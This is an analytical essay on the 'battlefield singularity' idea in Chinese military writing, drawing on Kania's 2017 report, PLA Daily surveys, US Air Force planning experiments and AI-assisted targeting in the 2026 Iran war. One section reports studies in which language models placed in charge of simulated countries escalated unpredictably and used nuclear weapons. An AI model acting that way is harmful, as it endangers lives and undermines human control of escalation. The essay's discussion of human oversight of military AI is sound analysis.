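# The "battlefield singularity" in Chinese military writing on artificial intelligence

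## What the 2017 report claims

The "battlefield singularity" is a predicted point at which human minds can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and operations in combat. Some writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, expect artificial intelligence to bring armies to that point. Commanders would then have to supervise the machines doing the fighting instead of directing each action themselves.

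English readers know the idea from Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, a report that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense policy think tank, published on November 28, 2017. Kania, then an adjunct fellow at the center, specialized in Chinese defense innovation. Paul Scharre, who ran the center's technology program, wrote the preface. Kania used publicly available Chinese-language press reports, government plans, articles by civilian and military scholars, technical papers and patents. She also talked to PLA academics. She had already put the idea forward in June 2017 in a shorter essay, *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, in the online journal The Strategy Bridge.

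The singularity takes up little of the report, despite the report's title. Kania gives it one sentence in the summary and a couple of paragraphs in a chapter on PLA strategic thinking, then returns to it briefly when she compares Chinese and American command. Most of the rest surveys research on drones and swarms, intelligence analysis, war-gaming, cyber and electronic warfare, and command decision support, which is software that assesses a situation and proposes or compares plans for a commander. Kania expects China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the sharing of research between civilian firms and the armed forces, to speed much of this work.

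### From informatized to intelligentized war

The prediction is part of a broader Chinese account of military history. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes how Chinese doctrine divides the country's military modernization into three overlapping phases: mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Mechanization is the phase of engines and armor. "Informatized" warfare (信息化) is the PLA's term for war shaped by information technology, networks and precision weapons. "Intelligentized" warfare (智能化) is the expected next stage, in which AI is as central as information technology is now. Kania acknowledges that "smart" would also work as a translation, but prefers the clumsier "intelligentized" partly because it parallels "informatized".

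Each stage creates a problem for the next one to solve. By 2017 the PLA had put information technology into its weapons and was networking its sensors and headquarters, and its commanders had more data than they could use. Chinese writers called the processing of sensor data and raw intelligence a "bottleneck". In Kania's account, intelligentization is first of all a remedy for this overload, because machines would process the information at a scale and speed that staff officers cannot match. This leads easily to the idea that the same speed could beat an enemy.

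PLA strategists saw the plan as urgent because they feared a second "generational gap" with the American military, having failed to keep up when information technology changed American warfare. They followed the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy especially closely, a mid-2010s program to preserve the American military lead through AI, robotics and autonomous systems. Kania finds that PLA writers took most of their concepts of human-machine teamwork from American writing, often without defining them clearly, so the Chinese debate was less original than its vocabulary suggests.

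Chinese military thinkers saw AI as an opportunity as well as a danger. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military command body, urged the PLA to use disruptive technology to "change paradigms". That phrase translates a Chinese idiom that literally means overtaking another car on a bend.

### The OODA loop and the human in the loop

The argument involves two different loops. John Boyd, an American colonel, described decision-making in combat as a repeating cycle of four steps: observe (gather information), orient (make sense of it), decide, and act. The initials give the "OODA loop", a concept that Kania often finds in PLA writing. Combat tempo is the rate at which a force completes these cycles against an opponent. A force with the higher tempo can act on a situation before its opponent has understood it.

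The phrase "human in the loop" also comes from control engineering. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Later writers added positions in between. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the version most defense analysts would recognize, with the person in, on or out of the loop.

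The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft at close range, can illustrate all three positions. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a sailor normally controls it directly. The sailor is then *in the loop*, because the gun does not fire at a target until a person has approved it. If more missiles arrive than one person can track, the sailor can switch to an automatic mode, in which the gun picks its targets and fires by itself. The sailor is now *on the loop*, watching and able to shut the gun down. If the gun had no off switch, or the attack came so fast that the shooting was over before anyone could reach the switch, the sailor would be *out of the loop*, because no one could intervene in time.

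The alteration is smaller than it looks, because Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that in very short engagements a supervisor may be unable to prevent a wrong shot and can only stop the ones after it. When engagements are fast enough, a person who is supposed to be on the loop is therefore effectively out of it.

Horowitz and DiNapoli both now want to drop this vocabulary from American policy. DiNapoli objects that a person's position depends on how broadly one defines the loop. The sailor who switches the Phalanx to automatic has decided to use force, so she is still in the loop if it includes that decision. The objection is a good one, but the terms are hard to avoid in this subject because PLA theorists adopted them too. Kania found them in a Chinese patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones.

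### How speed would displace people

Kania gives every part of the case for a battlefield singularity but never sets them out as one continuous argument. The first part is that AI shortens every stage of Boyd's cycle. Software speeds up observation by sifting satellite images and merging the feeds of many sensors. It assembles the results into a picture of the battle, which helps officers orient themselves sooner. Decision support then offers the commander ready-made options. PLA researchers studied an American project of this kind, Deep Green, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran in the mid-2000s. Deep Green was meant to generate and evaluate courses of action and so keep the enemy "firmly inside our decision cycle". Missiles and drones that navigate on their own or coordinate with one another speed up the last stage, action.

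The side that completes the cycle faster gains the initiative, because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. The slower side then has a strong reason to automate too, even if it has ethical objections. Kania says that if China or Russia pursued full autonomy without the constraints the United States observes, the US military could be at a disadvantage or under pressure to adapt. She also thinks such a race could make a crisis harder to control.

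A hypothetical example shows why human approval then becomes the obstacle. Suppose one full cycle takes ten minutes, and an officer spends one of them approving the strike. Leaving the officer out would save a tenth of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. If software cuts the other nine minutes to six seconds, the cycle takes 66 seconds, and the approval still takes 60 of them. Without the approval, the force could complete eleven cycles in the time it now needs for one.

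At this stage, according to the Chinese source Kania cites, intelligent machines become the main fighters, while humans remain as planners, administrators and commanders. Humans keep the final authority and set the aims, but do not take part in each decision. Kania repeated the point for a wider public that December in her *Foreign Affairs* article *Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Power*, in which people move into supervisory roles and unmanned systems do most of the fighting.

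The report is less clear about what role this leaves for the human. In the passage on the singularity, Kania describes a person *on* the loop. In her summary she writes that the PLA might be readier than others to take humans *out* of the loop, and later that some in the PLA recognize that future war could require it. These predictions have very different consequences for law and policy. The argument favors the more drastic one, because if combat moves faster than human thought, a supervisor cannot follow it well enough to know when to step in, and the "final authority" covers only what the commander decided before the fighting began.

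Kania also questions whether an officer who approves every strike is really "in the loop" if the officer relies on intelligence that machine learning has selected and interpreted. Human control could therefore weaken well before anyone removes the approval step.

The argument relies on two weak assumptions. The first is that a person must give approval in every cycle, when people can also approve a plan or a set of rules in advance, as the Phalanx operator does. The second is that the side with the faster cycle wins. Kania is more cautious. She writes that it "remains unclear when, whether, and in what contexts" more autonomy will bring a clear advantage, and she describes a human in the loop as a liability only in certain contexts. Her report contains no experiment or combat record that would settle the question.

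### A singularity of speed

The battlefield singularity, unlike the technological singularity, doesn't require superintelligence. The technological singularity is the hypothetical moment when AI systems start to improve themselves and soon surpass human intelligence in every field. Kania states in a footnote that by "AI" she means narrow AI, such as expert systems, machine learning, computer vision and robotic swarms. Her threshold depends on whether the fighting moves faster than humans can think. A machine can act faster than a person can think without being very intelligent, as the Phalanx does when it fires in automatic mode.

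Taken literally, the prediction had come true in limited parts of the battlefield long before 2017. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that were using or developing defensive weapons with a human-supervised automatic mode, meant for attacks that leave a person no time to respond. These weapons shoot at missiles, rockets and aircraft, never at people, and they protect ships, bases and vehicles with crews on the spot. The PLA writers whom Kania has in mind expect people to become too slow for the conduct of operations as well, including decisions about what to attack and which forces to commit. That is a far larger claim, and the existence of automatic defensive weapons does little to support it.

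### How sure Kania was

Kania hedged her claims more than the title suggests. She described the PLA as being in the early stages of "speculation and experimentation" with AI, and called her own analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative" because little information was available. She could not judge how sophisticated most of the Chinese systems were. As far as she could tell, the PLA had no formal strategy for AI, and its officers and academics shared no coherent theory of AI in war. She suspected that technical officers and operational commanders saw the subject differently. Some of the enthusiasm struck her as "perhaps irrational", though she also cited PLA authors who warned that AI was not all-powerful.

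Kania gives reasons on both sides of whether China would hand decisions to machines. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, had predicted that authoritarian governments, which see people as the weak part of the machine, would drift toward total automation. Some of what Kania knew about the PLA fits this prediction. Its senior commanders distrust their subordinates, and many practice "skip-echelon command", bypassing intermediate officers to direct units and even individual weapons. Software that needs no judgment from junior officers could appeal to them.

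But commanders who won't delegate to junior officers may not want to delegate to algorithms either. The Chinese military also answers to the Communist Party, which gives it another reason for caution. Kania notes that the Chinese company Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party. Liu Guozhi expected human and machine intelligence combined to surpass either alone. Kania concludes that a rapid move to full autonomy is unlikely.

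She is also careful to attribute the idea of a singularity to "certain PLA thinkers", never to the PLA as a whole. Even the plural may overstate how many there were, since her notes for the prediction all lead to one March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College.

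## What Chinese military texts show

### One article from March 2016

Chen's article appeared on March 18, 2016, on China Military Online, the PLA's official news site. Kania translates its title as "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game". The article is her only source for the singularity in both the report and her earlier essay in The Strategy Bridge.

The full phrase "battlefield singularity" may well be Kania's own rather than an established Chinese term. The only Chinese she prints for it is 奇点 ("singularity"), and she leaves "battlefield" outside the quotation marks. The compound 战场奇点 ("battlefield singularity") appears nowhere in her report, including the notes, and nothing there shows that Chen or any other PLA writer used it.

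Other PLA authors shared the concern with speed. Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya of the PLA's National Defense University wrote in 2016 about the problems AI would create for command, and Kania cites them when she suggests that the need to think faster could make armies rely more on machines. *Light Warfare*, a 2015 book from the PLA's own press, predicts that autonomous systems and directed-energy weapons such as lasers will make "zero-hour" attacks possible. Among the authors Kania cites, only Chen describes a threshold beyond which a commander can no longer follow the fighting.

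Chen keeps commanders on the loop, with final authority. Kania's more alarming suggestion, that the PLA might take them out of it, has much thinner support. She cites no Chinese text for it. In a footnote, she concedes that the PLA probably has no consensus on the matter, but calls it "noteworthy that PLA thinkers openly discuss this possibility", without naming any of them. She may have heard the view from the PLA academics she talked to, but a reader can't check that.

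Her position became more cautious during 2017. In June she wrote in The Strategy Bridge that the PLA's habits could incline it to exploit AI "without constraints due to concerns about keeping humans 'in the loop'". By November she had added reasons why Chinese commanders might refuse to give up control.

### Go as a model of command

Three days before Chen's article appeared, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo finished beating the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. PLA writers responded quickly. On March 24 Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who led the PLA's work on computerized war games, asked in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, who would be the "big winner" of future war between man and machine. On April 2 the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for command. The participants came from the National Defense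 University, the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Science, which drafts the PLA's strategy and doctrine. Kania concludes that the match shaped Chinese military thinking about AI more than any war had.

The PLA had good reason to take an interest in AlphaGo. It has little recent combat experience and makes up for this with simulations and war games, and Go is an ancient Chinese game of strategy. In *PLA Daily* in June 2017, after AlphaGo had beaten China's best players, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander facing a mighty army. If the comparison holds, a program that plans better than the best Go player might one day plan better than a general.

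Unlike commanders in war, Go players see the whole board, and the rules never change. A program can play itself millions of times and learn from a clear result each time. Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao recognized this difference. They wrote that an army struggles to collect enough data about its own forces, let alone the enemy's, and that the creative side of command could not yet be automated. Kania reasonably cites their article as evidence of both Chinese enthusiasm and Chinese doubt.

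AlphaGo's victory is also poor evidence that AI will speed up command. Players take turns, and Lee had two hours of thinking time before stricter time limits applied. AlphaGo won because it chose better moves. A commander has reason to consult a machine with better judgment, but no reason to step aside unless there is no time to consult it. PLA writers expected AI to both correct human weaknesses and quicken the command cycle. Chen Hanghui's singularity depends on the quicker cycle.

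In August 2016 the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that AlphaGo had shown the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command, planning and decision support. It urged the PLA to use such technology to assist commanders in a new joint command system. The article matters far more than one by a college instructor or researcher, because the Joint Staff can shape what the PLA builds.

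### Distrust of officers and distrust of machines

Distrust of subordinates gives some senior PLA officers a motive to automate, and so does the wish to make command "scientific". Kania describes a tradition in which PLA theorists treat war as a subject for "military science" and derive tactics from the technology available. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, who led the ground forces of the Northern Theater Command, wrote in 2017 that big data and cloud computing could help commanders overcome the "fog of war". Kania worries that leaders with this outlook may trust software more than it deserves. Two PLA writers even imagined AI helping small, remote units with missions, ideological work and psychological counseling.

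*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute, raises the possibility that the leadership will turn to AI-enabled command to guard against disloyal officers if corruption persists in the high ranks. This is an outside forecast about the leadership's motives. The study also lists obstacles to an eventual "command brain", including political risk, bias, unreliable systems, and too little trustworthy data and talent.

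Commanders' reluctance to delegate and the Party's fear for its authority both work against all this. The reluctance is clear in the handling of strategic forces. By 2017 the Central Military Commission directly controlled the missile force and the Strategic Support Force, which then handled space, cyber and electronic warfare. Another difficulty is practical. Automated systems often need better-trained people to run them, and a shortage of such people is one of the problems the PLA hopes AI will solve.

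Automation strengthens the center if the software carries out a general's orders without going through the staffs below him, but weakens it if the software decides for him. PLA command culture therefore gives good reason to expect the automation of junior officers' work, but not much reason to expect the high command to automate its own. Chen's prediction extends to the conduct of operations, where automation would take decisions away from senior commanders.

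### A year of PLA Daily

Kania gathered her sources by subject, so she can't show how common any view was. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, came closer to doing so in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). He examined every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, about 370 in all, and found that 132 of them, or 36 percent, referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. Of the four uses he counted, decision-making was the most common, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons with 27, "cognitive domain operations" with 14, and situational awareness with 10. Cognitive domain operations try to influence what an enemy population or its leaders think and feel.

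Takagi counted those 40 articles by subject, not by whether their writers favored machine command. Many of the writers expected AI only to help commanders decide faster and so gain the initiative. Some went further and forecast three phases. In the first, a language model trained on past wars answers a commander's questions about similar cases. In the second, the commander gives the model general guidance and it drafts whole operational plans. In the last, AI runs the process from planning through combat and "will dominate battlefield decisionmaking".

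This forecast is close to Chen's, but the argument for it is mostly about AI's ability. *PLA Daily* pointed out that AI had beaten 90 percent of candidates on the American bar exam and concluded that it could probably surpass most commanders. It also cited AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that had beaten the older program at Go without studying any human games. Perhaps, it argued, AI could likewise learn to predict future wars without human experience, and then only another AI could defeat it. But AlphaZero started with the exact rules of Go, and nobody can write down the rules of a war in the same way.

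Takagi also found authors in the same newspaper warning that military operations could outpace political leaders and let a crisis spiral out of control. Chen described the same gap between machine and human tempo, but these authors did not welcome it. Others doubted that the machines themselves could keep up, because an AI system would need enormous computing power to relearn within minutes or seconds as a battle changed. Some thought only quantum computers could provide that much power.

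Writers raised many other doubts. Most battlefield data arrives without the labels that many learning systems need, and an enemy will mix false data with true. Some feared that AI without ethics or empathy could get out of control and kill civilians, and they wanted a human in the loop. One reassuring argument was that until the *technological* singularity arrives, AI can approach human intelligence but not surpass it, so people will remain the supreme rulers of the battlefield. This doesn't answer Chen, because his threshold doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

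The optimists replied that critics were judging future AI by current systems. They argued that new abilities may emerge if models grow large enough, as ChatGPT seemed to show. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, which strengthens their reply to critics who thought the systems weren't intelligent enough, but does much less to answer concerns about missing data and enemy deception.

Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the weaknesses of AI about as well as American writers do, but is betting on the technology anyway because it hopes to design a new form of war and make its opponents respond. He leaves open whether the bet will fail, like the 1920s theory that bombers alone could win wars, or succeed, like the German tank tactics that defeated France in 1940.

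In 2017 Kania found only limited discussion of law and ethics in PLA writing on AI, and she took this as a sign that China might face fewer constraints. Six years later Takagi found that many authors raised the laws of war, accidental first strikes and weapons that escape control. The two studies used different samples, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Still, the 2017 finding is old evidence about the PLA today.

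### Partnership, and a smaller revolution

Other surveys of the literature found more interest in commanders working with AI than in AI taking over command. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Military as Seen by the PLA* (Masafumi Iida, 2020), a Japanese-language study from the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, reports that PLA writers expected "human-machine joint decision-making" to become the main form of command. The commander and the AI would make up for each other's weaknesses. Drones would do most of the fighting at the front, while people would withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns.

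That resembles Chen's division of labor, except that in Iida's account commanders still take part in running a campaign, while in Chen's they can no longer follow each decision in combat. CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found that defense experts saw serious technical barriers to using military AI at all.

Chinese researchers were also looking for ways to make humans faster. By 2020 the PLA's interest in "hybrid intelligence", a blend of human and machine thinking, had reached its highest levels, and some of this work involved direct brain-computer interfaces. If such interfaces ever worked well in combat, they would push Chen's threshold further off, because it depends on human speed.

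Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University, questioned whether AI was bringing a new age of war. In *The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance* (2020), they describe current AI as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. They examine how AI affects the existing "informatized" system of combat at three levels. It makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, lets those units form decentralized networks that can change shape and survive losses, and speeds up Boyd's decision cycle.

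Jia and Wang accept the premise about speed but reject the conclusion that war will break with the past and turn commanders into supervisors. In their view, war remains informatized but gains intelligent units, and a faster cycle gives an army an advantage within it. They also expect AI to strengthen conventional deterrence between great powers without upsetting nuclear deterrence, a much less alarming forecast than the one in *PLA Daily* about runaway crises.

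They describe AI as following explicit rules, but modern neural networks learn patterns that nobody wrote down. The wider argument doesn't depend on this description. Decentralized networks would also be an awkward fit for the PLA, because many of its commanders like to direct small units from above.

### From published theory to doctrine

An author's rank is some guide to an article's authority, but the outlet's rank can mislead. The Central Military Commission owns *PLA Daily*, yet within one year the newspaper published both forecasts that AI would dominate battlefield decisions and assurances that humans would always rule the battlefield. These positions can't both be policy, so the newspaper evidently lets theorists disagree, at least on this subject. No single article in it shows what the high command has decided.

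News reports often present one author's view as the position of the Chinese military. *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), in the Indian magazine *The Week*, describes a *PLA Daily* article whose author wanted AI to remain a tool under human guidance because it lacks self-awareness. The magazine presents this as a warning from the Chinese military to its own forces. Concluding from Chen's article that the PLA expects a singularity would be the same mistake in the opposite direction.

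Foreign readers also see only some of the material, and Chinese officials sometimes select it for them. In *China Daily*, an English-language state newspaper, Kania found a missile designer promising cruise missiles with "a very high level of AI and automation." She inferred from the use of English that the message was meant for a Western audience. Such claims may serve to impress or deter an opponent, regardless of how advanced the missiles actually are.

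PLA writers drew so heavily on the Third Offset and other American work that their agreement with American theorists is weak evidence that either side is right. But some Chinese work came long before the Third Offset. Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University published a book on intelligentized warfare in the early 2000s, and a Chinese engineer wrote about "missile intelligentization" in 2004. The idea of a singularity has also spread from Chinese to American writing. In *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre uses the word for his own scenario in which AI changes tactics so much that humans can't keep up.

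Formal documents would be better evidence of what the PLA intends, but the few relevant ones say little about who decides. The PLA's official 2011 dictionary defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The PLA thus had a category for such weapons five years before Chen wrote, but the definition does not specify when anyone may use them or who must approve an attack.

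Xi Jinping mentioned intelligentization three times at the Party congress of October 2022, according to Takagi. His endorsement makes AI a priority for the armed forces, but it doesn't commit them to any particular division of authority between commanders and machines. In 2024, eight years after Chen predicted the end of direct human command, the PLA's official strategy was still to win informatized wars. Chai and Hsieh (2024), writing from a Taiwanese defense institute in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, said the PLA might change that strategy to winning intelligentized wars.

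## Whether combat outruns human decisions

### Deadlines and backlogs

Combat can move too fast for human decisions in two ways. An attack can arrive before anyone has time to decide how to respond, or cases can accumulate faster than the available staff can judge them. A hypothetical example with realistic numbers shows the difference.

Because the Earth is curved, a radar 20 meters above the sea cannot detect a missile flying five meters above the waves until it is about 27 kilometers away. At 300 meters per second, just under the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in 90 seconds. At 850 meters per second, it takes 32 seconds. In that time the crew has to notice the missile, decide that it is hostile and fire a weapon that takes several seconds to reach it.

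Now suppose that software proposes 12 targets every minute and a supervisor needs 20 seconds to check each one. She can check only three a minute, so after five minutes 45 are waiting. Three more supervisors or slower software would solve this problem, whereas extra sailors would not give the ship more time.

Campaigns usually take much longer. A fleet that sails 2,000 kilometers at 20 knots is under way for about 54 hours. If its admiral first spends an hour reading the plan, the operation takes about 2 percent longer. Even if software wrote the plan in a second, the voyage would still take about 54 hours.

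### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

The case for speed is strongest when the target moves. If a mobile launcher leaves ten minutes after firing, a force that takes nine minutes to find it and decide to strike can destroy it, while one that takes eleven will hit an empty field every time. Over a whole campaign, such small differences could decide who wins. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the 2026 war with Iran, as saying that AI let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". But once a force can act within nine minutes, getting down to nine seconds adds little unless the launchers start leaving sooner.

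In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that AI makes people more important in war. They treat machine learning as cheaper statistical prediction, and say a decision also needs data, judgment and action. By judgment they mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a shorter version of the argument in The National Interest, uses the example of a weather forecast. A machine can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

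When an input becomes easier to get, people use more of it, and the inputs used with it become more valuable. AI makes prediction easier, so it increases the need for good data and clear judgment. Both are often scarce in war, because enemies hide and deceive and a government's aims may be vague or contradictory. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to bring uncertainty, friction inside military organizations and constant controversy.

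This argument is good against automated command but weaker against automated defense. A captain can make most of the necessary judgments before a missile appears, by deciding that the ship's guns may shoot at anything flying fast toward the ship. The aim is simple and stays the same during the attack. A general's aims conflict, and their relative importance changes as the war goes on, so nobody can settle them all in advance.

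The argument also doesn't show that armies will make time for judgment just because it has become more valuable. Machine prediction and human judgment may not stay separate, either. An essay for the nuclear policy network of CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the two will blur together in command.

### Missile defense

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries killed three friendly airmen. On March 23, one battery's software classified a returning British Tornado as a missile heading for the battery's radar. The battery did not receive the aircraft's identification signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board. On April 2, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that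 the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

The crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop, but a minute was enough only to approve the launch, not to discover that the software was wrong, especially for people whose training told them it was probably right. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily *automation bias*, and it varies between people. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with the help of advice. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public answering a survey in safety, so the result is weak evidence of how soldiers behave under attack, though it suggests that the right training could help.

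Automatic defenses like the Phalanx have long responded to fast missiles more quickly than people can decide what to do. So have parts of cyber defense, where software blocks hostile traffic within milliseconds under rules people wrote earlier, and analysts read the logs afterward. Such rules work best when everything that fits the description of a threat is a threat. They work less well when friendly aircraft share the sky with enemy missiles, as happened over Iraq.

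### Machines that plan battles

The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA) built a program called Prophet 1.0, which played human teams in a computerized war game at the PLA's National Defense University in September 2017. The program won seven games to one without human help, and in December it beat top teams three to one. Twelve games are a small sample, and the scores don't show whether Prophet won through better plans or simply through faster play.

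Later Chinese results were less one-sided. In 2023 another program, AlphaWar, played well enough that experienced military strategists took it for a human. But Stephen Chen reported in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that it still trailed the best strategists in coordinating units and using weapons.

In 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University announced that a system built on the Chinese language model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take a team of planners 48 hours. Reuters, in a report carried by CTech, could not verify this. The comparison is odd because the human team would spend only about 17 seconds on each scenario, which is too little time to plan. A more useful comparison would test whether the system finds a better plan than officers who study ten scenarios properly. The announcement gave no error rate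 for either the system or the human planners.

The US Air Force has published more detail about its own DASH experiments. In the second, in 2025, the software took under ten seconds to recommend ways of attacking targets and produced 30 times as many options as human teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par" with people, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. At 20 seconds per solution, an officer would need about 100 minutes to read the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem.

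The officer also could not safely skip reading the plans. A general who discussed the results with Breaking Defense (2025) described subtle mistakes, such as plans that used the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Subtle mistakes take a reviewer the longest to find. The general concluded that a human would still have to check the plans and make the decision.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, software from six companies and one Air Force team competed with American, Canadian and British personnel at drawing up "courses of action", or outline plans for problems such as a long-range strike or the protection of a drifting warship. The people took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

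This is evidence that machines can beat people at a planning task on both speed and quality, but it compares the best machine with typical people working outside their specialties. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said the organizers wanted the participants under stress (Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). They gave them unfamiliar problems to solve in an hour, after about 20 pages of reading. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the winning tool had cleaned up all the briefing data so that its software could read it. Ohlund considered none of the companies' tools ready for operational use. The Air Force also counts drawing up courses of action as one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

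In May 2026 the Air Force linked software for three of these functions in a larger test. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking, but completed five or six in that time with the tool. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported this before the analysis was finished, so it is one user's impression, without an error rate.

All these tests leave out most of what makes command difficult. The third DASH experiment used unclassified substitutes for real data, and the organizers introduced bad weather manually. No enemy was feeding the software false reports, and no lives depended on the plans. Secret programs may be more advanced. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how mature military planning systems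 are.

### War games about escalation

A force that plans well can still start a war unintentionally. Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems in a crisis in East Asia. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game is limited evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, because a machine that responds to an incident immediately leaves neither government time to find out whether the incident was an accident.

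Other researchers have let language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put each of five models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The problem has persisted in more capable models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of them.

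The models in these games played turn by turn and had all the time they needed, so the results concern the quality of machine judgment more than its speed. The results also do not show what the same models would recommend to a president who could reject their advice. They still give a reason to keep people in charge of escalation, even where a machine would decide faster.

### Targeting in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, was the largest test of AI-assisted targeting so far. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. They relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map.

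CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven uses image recognition to draw a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects it, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and gives the order from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as the American cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

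People approved the strikes in Iran, at least formally. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. Intelligence staff compile possible targets and a "no-strike" list, specialists match targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders for aircrews. The Pentagon has not published how long anyone spent on each target. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, called the time for review "exceedingly small".

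A strike on the first day showed how little human approval can mean. American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the neighboring military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed it as military, although a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, but *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in it. They said that staff had cut target vetting from hours to minutes with Maven's help, and that some expected the software to flag outdated intelligence, which it did not do. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the retired general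 David Petraeus's belief that a human made the final decision, which would mean that person approved the strike without knowing the target was a school.

Minab is a poor example of the battlefield singularity because the United States, unlike a ship under attack, set its own deadline. It chose the day of the attack and the number of targets. The school was a fixed site, and its entry in the database was years old. Spending an hour checking each of 1,000 targets would take 125 people one eight-hour shift, and the 2003 cell had many times that number. A planner could argue that hitting everything at once protects American troops from retaliation. That is a fair reason for a fast first day, but not for rushing the vetting of fixed sites, which staff can do weeks earlier.

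Other decisions weakened the review. By Erfan's account, the Pentagon had cut about 90 percent of its staff for preventing civilian harm, and the team at the command responsible for Iran had shrunk from ten people to one. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. An analyst had noticed the changes at the school in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main database. A slower process that relied on the same database could have led to the same mistake.

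CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigor. That may be true when a trained analyst has time to use the software properly, but it doesn't describe the first day in Iran. In an account published by GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, says that language models raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding even though commanders make the final call.

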